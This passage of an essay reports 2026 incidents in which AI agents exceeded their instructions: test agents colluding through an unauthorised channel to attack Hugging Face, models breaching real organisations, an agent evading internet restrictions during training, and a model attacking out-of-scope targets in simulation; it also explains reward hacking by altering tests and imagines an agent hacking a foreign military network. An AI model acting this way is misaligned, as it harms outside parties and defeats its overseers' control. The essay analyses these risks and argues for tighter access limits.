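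### The agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026

Simulations do not show whether models would behave this way with real tools. In July 2026, agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI's own account, attributes the attack to a large group of OpenAI's agents, which were being tested by OpenAI for hacking skill. The test did not call for an attack on an outside company.

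METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' messages and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents were supposed to be working separately, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test scored them. People had given the agents the goal of doing well in the test but had not asked them to attack in pursuit of it.

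Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company found three of its models had broken into real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. The people who ran the tests are partly to blame in such cases, but a faulty setup does not explain why an agent carried on once it was outside its assigned task.

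The UK's AI Security Institute later ran a test entirely in simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, so the result does not show how often the public version would do this. The comparison suggests that a more capable model can be more likely to overstep its task.

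In September, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the training run. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) then reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release the model, so it evidently thought the problem was serious.

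### Why unrequested steps need no consciousness

Agents can learn to overstep their instructions through ordinary training, in which developers give a model many tasks and strengthen the behaviour that scores well. Suppose an agent has to fix a program and the scorer checks only whether the final tests pass. The agent repairs the program in some attempts and alters the tests in others. Both methods receive full marks, so training strengthens both. The agent may later alter a real customer's tests, although nobody wanted it to.

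Similarly, programmers give a chess program the goal of winning, and it may sacrifice its queen to do so even though they did not tell it to. The rules of chess limit what the program can do, but an agent with access to a computer network has many more possible moves, including some its developers did not foresee.

Puwal may therefore still be right that no AI is aware of itself, and people did supply the goals in these incidents. But his reassurance also depends on the assumption that a system without independent thought will not act against the wishes of the people in charge of it, and the incidents of 2026 show that this is false.

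These results do not show that an AI model could seize nuclear weapons. The July agents attacked a company's computers during a hacking test, a task their developers had prepared them for. A nuclear launch depends on coded locks, crews who must act together and equipment that is often too old to run current AI. An agent would have to defeat several kinds of protection, some of them physical, and breaking into one company's network is weak evidence that it could.

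A more plausible danger lies in the intelligence and planning networks around the nuclear forces. An analyst might ask an agent to find out whether a foreign missile unit has left its base. If its satellite images were two days old, the agent might break into a foreign military network to get newer information, while still pursuing exactly the goal the analyst gave it. The foreign government might discover the intrusion during a crisis and mistake it for preparation for an attack. Limits on the agent's tools and network access would address this danger more directly than a rule about who may order a launch.
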